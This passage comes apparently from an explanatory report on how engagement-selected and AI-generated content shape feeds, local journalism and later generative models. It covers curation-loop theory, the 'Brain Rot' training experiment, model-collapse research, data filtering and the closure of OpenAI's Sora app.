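Doubt about real footage is a separate harm. In the Xue study, people rejected more than a third of the genuine clips. The study can't show whether trust has fallen, because nobody gave the same test to similar people before AI video became common. The discussion experiment by Møller and colleagues, in which AI tools made people more suspicious of each other, comes closer to showing cause and effect. But it tested written comments, and the effect may be different for footage.

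To measure how AI videos affect trust in real footage, researchers could randomly assign some people to a feed with many AI videos for several weeks, then ask all participants whether the same set of real clips looks genuine. Engagement data are a poor substitute because a platform records the same swipe whether someone thinks a real flood video is fake or has no interest in floods.

### Reporting that nobody pays for

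Most of the value of a news investigation can go to people who never read it. Suppose a local paper spends $20,000 to discover that the council has overpaid a contractor by $500,000, and the council recovers the money. If 5,000 people read the article and each visit earns five cents in advertising, the paper receives $250. Every taxpayer in the town benefits, but the engagement data include only the 5,000 visits, fewer than a popular entertainment video might get in an hour.

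Papers have always had this problem, and subscriptions, donations and profitable sports pages have helped cover the difference. AI-generated content could make it worse by drawing away some of the readers whose attention makes those pages profitable. AI summaries could also draw readers away by answering their questions before they reach the paper's site. The 38% fall in clicks from search results suggests how large the effect of summaries could be, although it covers all kinds of sites and doesn't measure how many reporters lost their jobs.

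Earlier research on news aggregators suggests that summaries don't always reduce news reading. A study by Athey, Mobius and Pál, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that overall news reading fell by roughly 20% when Google News closed in Spain in 2014. People had been using the service to find articles they would otherwise have missed. But Google News showed only a headline and a sentence or two, which gave readers more reason to click than a full AI-written answer does.

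Newspapers are also using AI. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly at small local outlets. This could improve reporting if editors use AI for routine work, such as writing up football scores, and spend the time saved attending council meetings. It could also weaken reporting if they use AI to fill pages after dismissing the people who covered those meetings.

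Counting articles or clicks would not distinguish these two papers. When few people in a town read about their council, it may be because they don't care about it or because nobody is covering it. Researchers could learn more by counting how many council meetings a reporter attended in person before and after the local paper lost its search traffic.

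## What theory predicts when models train on engagement-selected AI content

People's choices among AI-generated items can shape later models even if no company trains a generator on clicks. Midjourney, an image generator, produces four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of images that users chose to enlarge, so a model trained on it learns only from the images people preferred. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if developers repeatedly train a new model on people's favourite outputs from the previous one.

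### The selection loop

Each round of the loop has three steps:

1. The current model generates K items.
2. A person picks one of them. The chance of picking item x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r for all K items, where r is an item's appeal.
3. After many such picks, the next model trains on the chosen items and learns to produce them in the same proportions.

An item with e^r = 2 is twice as likely to win as an item with e^r = 1 in the same set. If K is large, the luck of the draw averages out, and the update becomes:

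p_next(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) ÷ E[e^r]

Here p(x) is the item's share of the model's output, and E[e^r] is the average of e^r across that output. Items gain share if their e^r is above this average and lose share if it is below. Shares change less with smaller sets, because no item's share can grow more than K-fold in a round.

Ferbach and colleagues treat r as a measure of human preference. Reading it as engagement is an interpretation, but it fits the formula. If a developer collects a copy of a clip every time someone reposts it, the clip enters the training data in proportion to its reposts, and e^r is its repost rate. In that case r reflects anything that makes people repost, such as anger or a misleading title.

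Selection acts most strongly on whatever varies most. In the earlier model of clips with value and a hook, one round of the update raises the average of each by its variance. If both have a standard deviation of one, both averages rise by one unit. If a generator triples the hook's standard deviation, the average hook rises by nine units, while the average value still rises by one.

### Why appeal rises and variety falls

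The proof is short when K is large. Write w for e^r. After one round, the average of w is:

E_next[w] = E[w²] ÷ E[w] = E[w] + Var[w] ÷ E[w]

A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls, and it rises whenever some items are more appealing than others. The average also can't exceed the w of the most appealing item, so the gains must shrink towards zero, and the variance with them. Ferbach and colleagues prove the same result for any K of at least two, as long as there is a limit to how appealing the first model's items can be.

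Zero variance means the surviving items are equally appealing, but they may differ in other ways. The loop ends with the first model's most appealing items in their original proportions, so if a cat clip and a dog clip tie for most appealing, both survive. Exact ties are probably rare, though, and when K is large, an item whose e^r is 1% higher than a rival's doubles its share relative to that rival in about 70 rounds.

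Selection can also change traits that nobody selected for. In one test, Ferbach and colleagues kept the pictures that an image classifier recognised most confidently, regardless of subject. Some subjects are easier to recognise than others, and the mix became steadily more uneven.

The loop is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. RLHF works much like the training of Meta's ad-writing model, except that its reward model learns from people's choices between answers instead of from clicks. As before, β sets the penalty on drift from the starting model, p₀. The generator that best balances reward against this penalty produces each item in proportion to p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β). After t rounds of selection with large K, the loop produces each item in proportion to p₀(x) × e^(t × r(x)), which is the same distribution when β = 1/t.

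A company that uses RLHF sets β, the strength of the penalty on drift, and can stop training when the output gets worse. If selection happens through what people post on the web, nobody sets β, and it falls with each new generation of models. After ten generations, it is a tenth of what it was after one.

### A worked example

Suppose K is large and 10% of a model's items are catchy, with e^r = 2, while the rest have e^r = 1. The table shows the catchy share when each new model trains only on selected output, and when half of each round's training data is original data, 10% of which is catchy.

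| Round | Only selected output | Half original data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 14% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% |
| 3 | 47% | 20% |
| 4 | 64% | 22% |
| 5 | 78% | 23% |
| Long run | 100% | 25% |

If the model trains only on selected output, the ratio of catchy to other items doubles every round, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9. If half the training data is original, a catchy share of s becomes 0.05 + 0.5 × 2s/(1 + s) in the next round, and the share stops changing at s = 0.25.

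In the first case, the average of e^r rises from 1.1 to 2. A manager who tracked only that average would see an 82% improvement, even though the model no longer makes nine tenths of what it used to. Selection can therefore raise the measured reward while diversity falls. Original data limits the drift, but the catchy share still rises to two and a half times its original level.

The share of catchy items in a model's output depends heavily on how much original data each training round includes. That share settles at 82% when 10% of the training data is original, at 57% when 25% is, and at 13% when 75% is. Original data can also undo earlier drift. A model that already produces 90% catchy items would fall back to 25% if half of its training data were original from then on.

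General guarantees require more original data than this example does. When people choose among K items, Ferbach and colleagues can guarantee a limit on total drift only if original data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the training set, or 75% when K is four. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) need the same proportion to prove that the loop reaches a single end state at a steady rate. Below that level the loop may still settle, as it does in the example.

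They also show that a loop without original data is sensitive to tiny differences in appeal. Two equally appealing clips would keep their shares forever, but if one gained the slightest advantage, it would eventually replace the other. With enough original data, a small change in appeal changes the result only slightly.

The original data must also not shift toward what is popular. If human creators responded to popularity by making a quarter of their own work catchy, the model in the example would settle at 42% catchy items instead of 25%. If they matched the model's latest output after every round, catchy items would still take over completely, though more slowly.

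### When groups with different tastes choose

The loop narrows towards one kind of item because everybody's choices follow the same r. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, give two groups different preferences, r₁ and r₂. For each set of items, the first group picks the winner with probability q and the second group picks it otherwise. With large K:

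p_next(x) = p(x) × (q × e^r₁(x) ÷ E[e^r₁] + (1 − q) × e^r₂(x) ÷ E[e^r₂])

If q is 0.3, the first group's choices always supply 30% of the next model's training data, however rare its favourites have become. This can keep those favourites from disappearing, but only if the two groups' tastes differ strongly. Otherwise, each group often picks the other's favourites.

Suppose two groups each prefer their own style by the same ratio, and the first group makes 30% of the picks. The table shows the long-run share of output in the first group's style.

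| Strength of each group's preference | Long-run share of the minority's style |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0% |
| 3 to 1 | 10% |
| 10 to 1 | 26% |
| 100 to 1 | 30% |

In this example the minority's style survives only if the preference ratio is greater than 70 to 30. Falahati and colleagues prove a more general result under four main conditions:

- The groups' shares of the picks stay fixed.
- The first model already makes some of each group's favourites.
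- The groups' favourites don't overlap, and neither group cares much for the other's.
- Nothing else appeals to both groups enough to gain share.

The last condition is easy to break. Suppose each group makes half the picks and gives its own favourites a weight (e^r) of 10, the other group's favourites a weight of 1, and a bland compromise a weight of 7. If the output is split evenly between the two sets of favourites, the average weight for each group is 5.5. The compromise starts to spread because its weight is higher than that average, and it keeps spreading until both sets of favourites have disappeared, even though neither group likes it best.

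When the groups' tastes are far enough apart, and each group likes all of its own favourites equally, the output approaches a weighted Nash bargaining solution. This solution maximises the product of the two groups' gains, with the first group's gain raised to the power q and the second's to the power 1 − q. Each group's gain is measured against what it would get if the other had its way completely. That gain is proportional to the group's share of the output, so the product is largest when the shares are q and 1 − q.

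Whether this is a fair compromise, as Falahati and colleagues call it, depends on where q comes from. It is based on the number of picks rather than the number of people, so if a tenth of users make 60% of the reposts, 60% of the output will reflect their tastes.

The assumption that q stays fixed fits a panel whose members must choose something from every set. It may not fit engagement, because people who see nothing they like can stop reposting. If everyone in the 30–70 split, with preferences of 10 to 1, instead reposts each item at a rate proportional to its weight, the minority's style gets an average weight of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, and the majority's gets 7.3. These averages never change, so the loop acts as if there were a single preference, and the minority's style vanishes instead of settling at 26%.

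Small differences between individuals don't prevent collapse. Zhao and colleagues model people whose choices vary randomly around a shared preference, and without original data the training loop still converges on whatever has the highest average appeal. Falahati and colleagues tested a mix of two preferences on ten classes of photograph. When both preferences had equal influence, the output was about as varied as if it came from three equally common classes. When their influence was split 70–30, nearly all the output came from one class.

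### When models train on each other's output

A web page may contain pictures from several generators, so a model can learn from people's choices among another model's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each train on original data, unselected AI output and human-selected AI output. Some of the AI output comes from the other model. They prove that the pair reaches a single stable state if original data makes up a large enough share of each training set.

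When a model trains only on its own output, and people select for the quality its developer measures, adding more selected data improves the model's score in that stable state. With two models, one developer adding more selected data can lower the score.

Suppose that in each round, people select captions that are one point clearer than usual but also one point less detailed. An image model trains on these captions, and its pictures help to train the next caption model. Through those pictures, half of any loss of detail carries over into the next round, and each point of lost detail makes the next captions one point less clear. Clarity rises one point above its original level after the first round, returns to that level after the second, and eventually settles one point below it. A developer who tested the captions after the first round would conclude that the selection had worked.

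These numbers are invented. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, also with captions and images. With their values, however, repeated retraining would push the models further and further from the stable state in which selection does harm, so the models would not normally reach it.

Their experiment with two image generators is better evidence. The first model's simulated users preferred warm colours, and the second model's preferred cool ones. The researchers raised the share of selected data in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. This improved the model's score with its own users when at most 30% of its AI-generated data came from the second model, but lowered it in a setting where that figure was higher. The score fell partly because some of the added data came from the second model and reflected its users' preference for cool colours.

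Zhang and colleagues also give conditions under which extra selection is certain to help. The selected data must push the model almost directly towards what its users want, and interaction with the other model must not distort that push much. A developer may find either condition hard to check, especially when the other model belongs to a competitor.

Ordinary performance tests can miss the interaction. In a further experiment, one model summarised long articles, another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on the other's data. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but they behaved differently on the other model's kind of text.

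### What if tastes change?

The results above assume that r is fixed, but people may come to like what they see often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes move slightly towards the model's average output after each round. Without original data, almost any item can become the only survivor if it starts with a large enough lead in both the output and people's tastes. With a fixed r, the most appealing item survives, but here an item can become the most appealing because it was common early on. Early luck had a similar effect in the feed modelled as an urn.

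Enough original data again leads to a single end state, whatever the starting point. But the proof by Wei and colleagues requires more than 95% original data even when the most appealing item is only twice as likely to win as the least appealing one. Preferences in their own image experiment were much sharper, so their formula would require almost all the data to be original. Yet the model stayed close to its original mix with 90% original data, so the proof is probably far too cautious to help a developer decide how much to collect.

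The makeup of the original data also matters. In another test, the researchers tried to keep each of four rare classes of picture above 8% of output. An even mix of all ten classes failed when it made up half of the training data. A mix favouring the rare classes succeeded when it made up only a third, though it cost about 7% more under their assumed prices.

People can also tire of catchy items. If this removes the items' advantage once they fill half the feed, their share in the worked example stops at 50%, even without original data. The model by Wei and colleagues leaves out this boredom, so its prediction of lock-in is probably too strong for feeds where novelty is part of the appeal.

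### What if developers filter the data?

Developers can weaken or cancel the effect of users' choices through what they include in a training set. In the worked example, a filter that discards half of the catchy items exactly offsets their advantage, so their share stays at 10%. If the filter discards only a third, catchy items still reach 66% of output after ten rounds. Keeping one copy of each item, however often people reposted it, would remove the advantage that comes from reposts. Users would then influence the training data only by choosing which items to post.

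A filter also brings in the developer's own preferences. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which a company selects items for training and the public then selects from the new model's output. If both have the same favourites, the output narrows to those. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If they don't overlap, the output narrows to the company's favourites, and the public's preferences decide only which of those remain.

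Here an item has to please both sides, unlike in the loop where two groups take turns picking winners and an item can survive by pleasing one of them. The researchers also prove that if the company and the public have different favourites, no loop of the kind they study can simultaneously keep the items that only one side likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting model.

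The company's advantage in *The Alignment Game* depends on how the paper's theory combines the two selections. Each new model copies the company's selection exactly, while the public's picks only join a growing pool of data. If every item had to pass both selections in each round, their order would not matter when K is large, because the weights would multiply. For example, if the company gave two clips weights of 3 and 2, and the public gave them weights of 1 and 2, the second clip would win by 4 to 3, although the company prefers the first. A developer's power over the result therefore depends on how its data pipeline combines the selections.

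### What if models learn imperfectly?

In these proofs, each new model usually reproduces the selected data exactly. A real model learns from a limited sample, so it can lose rare material by chance. If a style makes up 0.1% of the selected output, a sample of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of containing none of it. Without original data, a style that has disappeared from the training set may never return.

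Training on a model's own output can reduce variety even when people have no preference, although researchers dispute how serious this is in practice. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that when AI systems make choices for users and then retrain on records of those choices, the choices become more concentrated on a few options over repeated rounds.

Imperfect learning could also help, because a model that copies inexactly sometimes makes something new. The theory by Ferbach and colleagues can't represent this when training uses only selected output, because in it, training only changes the proportions of what the first model made. Their proof that the loop maximises appeal therefore applies only to items within that first model's range. A new kind of clip could appeal to people more than any of those items, but the theory can't predict whether the loop would ever produce one.

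## What experiments show about engagement-selected training data

The theory of curated training assumes that people's choices end up in the next model's training data. This does happen with language models, though usually less directly than in the formulas. Researchers have tested the two halves of this loop separately, by training some models on posts that people engaged with and others on the output of earlier models.

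### How engagement gets into a training corpus

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the training data for GPT-2, the language model it released in 2019. Much of the raw web was unintelligible, and paying people to sort it would have cost too much. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe collecting only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). They took this as a sign that people had found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting corpus, WebText, drew on 45 million links and contained about 8 million documents after cleaning.

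This selection was weak because a page with 3 karma counted as much as one with 30,000, and the researchers removed duplicates, so extra popularity didn't give a page more weight. In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied, by contrast, a more appealing item gains share in every round.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on choosing web text for training, used votes more indirectly. It trained a small classifier to tell 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web documents, and in its main setting kept the tenth of the corpus most like the good examples. Half of the good examples were questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, each paired with its highest-karma answer. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-generated instructions and answers. Votes on about 100,000 Reddit threads therefore helped determine which web pages were used for training.

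The classifier seems to have learned the format of those examples as much as their quality. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that the words that raised a page's score most included "Why", "Answer:" and "Question:", so a page about tides would have a better chance if it were written as a question and answer. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a classifier built the same way gave some nonsense a perfect score and some well-written, informative text a score of zero.

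Researchers still use the DataComp-LM filter. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it among current methods, and *GneissWeb* (2025) combined it with a second classifier, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *IMU-1* (2026) trained a small model partly on DCLM-edu, a subset of the pages that passed the filter.

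Popular pages can also enter a corpus several times. FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), combines 96 snapshots of the web. According to *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), FineWeb's makers found that removing duplicates across snapshots made models worse, because the recurring pages were better than the others. They kept the duplicates, so a page that appears in 50 snapshots can count 50 times. Popularity probably helps a page stay online and attract copies, though a dull government page can last just as long if it is well maintained.

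Meta trains models on adults' public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and Reddit has licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI. It is unclear whether any of these companies give popular posts extra weight in training.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

The most direct test of engagement-selected data comes from Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They took a public collection of a million Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 and made two training sets of about 1.2 million tokens each:

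- The "junk" set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total.
- The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no engagement at all.

They then gave four already trained language models extra training on these sets or mixtures of them, followed by brief training in following instructions. The models were Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 4B, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

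The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with all scores out of 100. In the reasoning test, the model answers school science questions after being told to think step by step. In one of the long-text tests, it has to find the most common words in a long list.

| Junk share of the extra training data | Reasoning | Finding common words | Long-text tests overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 89.7 |
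| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 71.0 |
| No Twitter data | 77.2 | 91.8 | 93.9 |

Scores fell as the junk share rose, but the first 20% lowered them very little. Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models. It lost 15 points on the same reasoning test when junk replaced the control posts, while the other three lost between 4 and 7. Qwen3 4B lost less than a point overall on the long-text tests.

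Llama's apparent change of personality got a good deal of attention, but it needs careful interpretation. Its psychopathy score, from a questionnaire about how to act in various situations, rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the junk posts. Training on the control posts, which were long, unpopular tweets, produced about half of that increase, raising the score to 39.7. In two of the other models, the score stayed below 3 after training on either set.

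Most of Llama's wrong answers on the reasoning test occurred because the model had stopped writing out its reasoning. Xing and colleagues found no reasoning at all in about 75% of the failures after junk training. On a version of the test that didn't ask for written reasoning, the gap between the junk-trained and control models was only 4.6 points. Llama seems to have lost the habit of writing out its reasoning more than its knowledge of science.

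The habit of thinking at length was hard to restore. The researchers trained the damaged model on up to 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, nearly five times as much text as the junk data. Its shortfall against the original model shrank from 23 points to 9 on the long-text tests, but only from 20 to 17 on reasoning. Most of the answers in the instruction dataset are short, so it may have been a poor way to teach the model to think at length again.

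### How much of the damage comes from popularity?

The junk posts were both short and popular, so the main result doesn't separate the effects of length and popularity. Xing and colleagues repeated the test, selecting posts by one property at a time. Selecting by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points on reasoning, compared with 10.0 for length alone. Length had a larger effect on the long-text tests (16.9 points against 13.7) and a much larger one on safety, measured by how readily the model followed harmful instructions (28.6 against 6.4).

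This is the best evidence that engagement carries information about training data that length doesn't. Tone may be part of the reason. The popular short posts expressed more anger and negative feeling than the control posts, much as Milli and colleagues found in the posts that Twitter's ranking favoured. Xing and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, since they didn't vary tone separately.

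The control posts were an unusual choice, however. Only 1.3% of the posts in the collection had more than 100 tokens, so a developer who scraped Twitter would get very few like them. The researchers later added two more realistic comparisons, random Twitter posts and C4, a standard corpus of cleaned web pages.

| Extra training data | Reasoning | Long-text tests overall | Risk of following harmful instructions |
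|---|---|---|---|
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long posts without engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |

Models trained on short, popular posts scored about 10 points worse on reasoning, 5 on long texts and 6 on safety than models trained on random posts. Most of the damage on the last two measures came from training on tweets of any kind. Selection explains more of the drop in reasoning, but its effect is smaller than the 15 points in the main comparison, and some of it must be due to the posts' length.

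The size of the effect also depends on the training method. When the researchers made each training step ten times smaller, the gap on the long-text tests fell from 19 points to 4, although the model also learned less from the posts. The only much larger model they tested, Llama 3 70B, dropped 5 points on a version of the reasoning test after junk training. They report no control run for it, so some of that drop may have come from further training of any kind.

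In this experiment, Llama 3 was trained on undiluted junk after its original training on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 12 million times the size of the junk set. Leaving some popular tweets in a huge corpus is quite different. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that models can perform well despite poor text when it is mixed in from the start. With enough training, a large enough model predicted text better when trained on an unfiltered web corpus than on filtered versions. The largest model tested had about a billion parameters, and predicting text well is not the same as reasoning well, but the result makes it unlikely that every popular, shallow post in a corpus does lasting harm.

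The Brain Rot study also provides little evidence about AI-generated content. It tested selection by engagement on one platform, Twitter. The posts date from 2021 to 2023, when people still wrote most of what was there, and the researchers did not separate out any AI-generated ones.

### What happens when models train on model output

The best-known experiments on AI-generated training data do not include engagement. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia articles. They then used the model to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on it, and continued this way for nine generations.

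When the researchers kept no original text in the training data, later models became clearly worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models' predictions worsened only slightly.

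Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early from late model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied. The main cause is that limited samples miss rare material by chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) compares this to rolling a die ten times and then making a new die that can produce only the numbers that came up.

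The models generated their text with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording. This probably made things worse, because each dataset leaned towards common phrases before any training.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected to the assumption that new data replace old data. Nobody deletes the web when a new model comes out. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, in one case replacing the stories with the latest model's output each time, and in another adding the output to everything that had come before. With replacement, error on the original kind of story rose from one generation to the next. With accumulation it stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories in this experiment were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

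Accumulating data helps partly because the models train on more text and partly because they keep seeing the original data. When the researchers replaced the data but made each new dataset as large as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly than with smaller datasets.

Their mathematics, for simple linear models, shows how large the difference can be. If the first model's error is e and every generation adds the same amount of data, the error after n generations is:

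replacing the data: e × n

replacing it with ever larger synthetic datasets: about e × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

accumulating the data: at most e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 generations these come to 100e, about 5.2e and about 1.6e. The last sum never exceeds 1.65e, even though the original data make up only 1% of the total after 100 generations and their share then approaches zero. Each generation's mistakes enter a larger pool than the previous generation's did, so they matter less. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves a related result for simple models, in which collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or stay in use.

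Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and error rose slowly even when they kept all the data. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. This loss is small by most measures of quality, but it matters to people who want pictures with those details.

### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

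Some of the dispute is about words. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) went through 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse:

1. Error on real data rises catastrophically.
2. Error on real data rises at all.
3. Error on real data keeps growing without limit.
4. The variety of the output shrinks towards zero.
5. The relationship between the amount of data and performance changes.
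6. Whole categories of content disappear or blur together.
7. Rare cases disappear.
8. The model produces things that the real data would never contain.

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse because they define collapse differently. In one experiment, error on generated faces doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, which is right under the second definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, using the third, said it wasn't.

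Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most publicised scenarios, in which future models become useless, are avoidable. Those scenarios mostly come from experiments that discard all the real data, whereas developers keep old data, add new data and filter both. The researchers do expect models to lose some rare material and whole categories of content, but say it is unclear how much or how fast. This seems a fair reading of the experiments but not a neutral one, since Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, two of the paper's four authors, also worked on the accumulation study.

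The definition matters in one of their arguments, which uses a simple model where each generation copies a random sample of the last. The time until only one item survives grows in proportion to the amount of data, so with as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But an item that appears only once is about as likely to vanish in the next generation from a large dataset as from a small one. More data therefore protects far better against total collapse (the fourth definition) than against the loss of rare items (the seventh).

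### What developers do with their data

Public recipes for training models mostly filter data by quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a developer collects examples of good text, trains a classifier to recognise them, and keeps the pages with the highest scores. A page's "quality" is therefore its resemblance to the examples, so the choice of examples largely determines which pages are kept.

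Newer recipes tend to rely on a model's scores for educational value. *IMU-1* uses these scores at every stage and raises the threshold as training goes on. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) has a model rate pages for factual accuracy, structure and "lesson engagement", and keeps those above the median on all three. The "lesson engagement" rating is the model's estimate of how engaging a page would be as a lesson, and uses no data on readers' behaviour.

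This shift reduces the direct influence of clicks and votes but does little to keep out AI-generated text, which is often fluent, tidy and well explained. A filter that selects for those qualities may let in more AI-generated text, just as some search models rank AI-written passages higher. The DataComp-LM filter seems especially likely to have this effect, since half of its good examples were AI-generated and "assistant." was among the words that most improved a page's score.

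Developers also add synthetic data on purpose. *IMU-1* includes Cosmopedia, a collection of AI-written textbook-style material, and a set of synthetic reasoning exercises, both of which must pass a quality threshold. Adding synthetic data this way gives developers more control than scraping popular AI-generated posts, because they can choose the subjects, discard weak examples and, in fields such as mathematics, check the answers.

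The origin of scraped text is harder to trace. Shumailov and colleagues called for AI companies to share information about where content comes from, and warned that later developers might struggle without pre-2023 web data or direct access to human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading companies already have such data. Licensing deals like Reddit's can secure newer posts, but people can paste AI-generated text into Reddit too.

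Outsiders can't check how well any of this works at the largest companies. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and creative work, notes that these companies mostly haven't disclosed how much they filter synthetic content out of their training data.

### Why better models can still be less varied

By August 2026, about a quarter of web pages contained some AI text. New models had become much better at mathematics, programming and science over the previous several years, when they should have been getting worse if any amount of AI text ruined the models trained on it. This is strong evidence against collapse in the sense of a general decline, at least for companies that choose their data carefully. It doesn't show whether AI text on the web helped or hurt, because developers also used more computing power, better filters and better training methods, and nobody has trained an equally large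 model on the same web without the AI text.

Progress on tests is much weaker evidence of variety, because most tests require only one correct answer per question. A model that solves every equation could still write nearly the same wedding speech for a thousand couples. Average scores also hide losses. If a dialect makes up 0.5% of a test and a model goes from getting all of that portion right to getting none of it right, the overall score falls by only half a point, which a small improvement elsewhere will offset.

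To detect this kind of loss, a developer could give successive models the same open-ended request many times and count the distinct answers. It could also test each model on a fixed set of rare material, such as recipes from small regions or slang from the 1970s, and report those scores separately. Choosing this material before training would matter, because people rarely notice that something is missing unless they are looking for it.

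### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments combined AI generation with real engagement. Xing and colleagues selected posts by engagement, but didn't study AI-generated posts or measure the variety of the models' output. Shumailov, Gerstgrasser and their colleagues trained models on AI output that no audience had chosen. The image experiments on curation did combine generation with selection, but they used a scoring rule in place of the public. That rule doesn't account for people getting bored, sharing things in disgust or falling for misleading titles.

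*Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the closed loop studied in model collapse research, where each model trains directly on the previous model's output, from the web, where people and institutions choose which machine-made text persists. Those choices can change the language a community uses even if no model ever trains on the result.

A reasonable experiment would use four training sets, with posts matched for length and subject:

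| | Chosen for high engagement | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | Set 1 | Set 2 |
| Human-made | Set 3 | Set 4 |

Researchers would train copies of the same model on each set, then test both skill and variety. Suppose the models trained on Sets 4, 3 and 2 give 100, 90 and 80 distinct answers, respectively, to an open-ended request. If the two effects add up, the model trained on Set 1 should give about 70. A result of 40 would mean that engagement and AI generation do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest, and a result of 85 would mean that users' choices had undone some of the damage. To study the loop itself, the researchers would have to publish the new model's output, let real people respond to it, and repeat the process for several generations.

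A first version of the experiment needn't be expensive, since the Brain Rot study used only about a million tokens per set. It is harder to know which popular posts are AI-generated, because detectors make mistakes and many creators don't label their work. Meta wouldn't have that problem with Vibes, because it runs the generator and records what people watch.

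## Can the growth of AI content be corrected?

OpenAI's Sora, the main rival to Vibes, closed within seven months of its launch. The cost of computing explains more of the closure than users' loss of interest or Altman's promise to change or drop Sora if most users didn't feel better off after six months. Defenders of engagement could say the mistake corrected itself because people lost interest, while people who favour limits might credit the promise.

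### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam* cites Appfigures estimates of 2.5 million downloads in October 2025, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. Downloads measure only new users, but Sora was losing regular users too. Kotaku cites a Wall Street Journal report that daily users peaked at a million and later fell below 500,000, or about one daily user for every twenty downloads.

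The Journal also reported that Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day. That figure comes from one unnamed person, although other outlets have repeated it as fact. If it is right, OpenAI was losing at least $2 a day on each daily user. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's advertising revenue was about 18 cents a day for each person who used its apps. To break even, Sora would have needed roughly eleven times that amount per daily user, on top of whatever it already earned.

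The feed's design probably added to the cost. According to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), the ranking favoured creativity and active participation over passive scrolling. It could use views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something and the user's ChatGPT history. OpenAI could also remove low-quality posts made mainly as engagement bait. Survey answers are not among the listed signals, though the list gives only examples.

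OpenAI therefore designed the ranking to reward making videos more than watching them. A remix takes new computation, whereas showing an existing clip to one more person costs almost nothing, so the feed would have cost more to run the better it met this goal.

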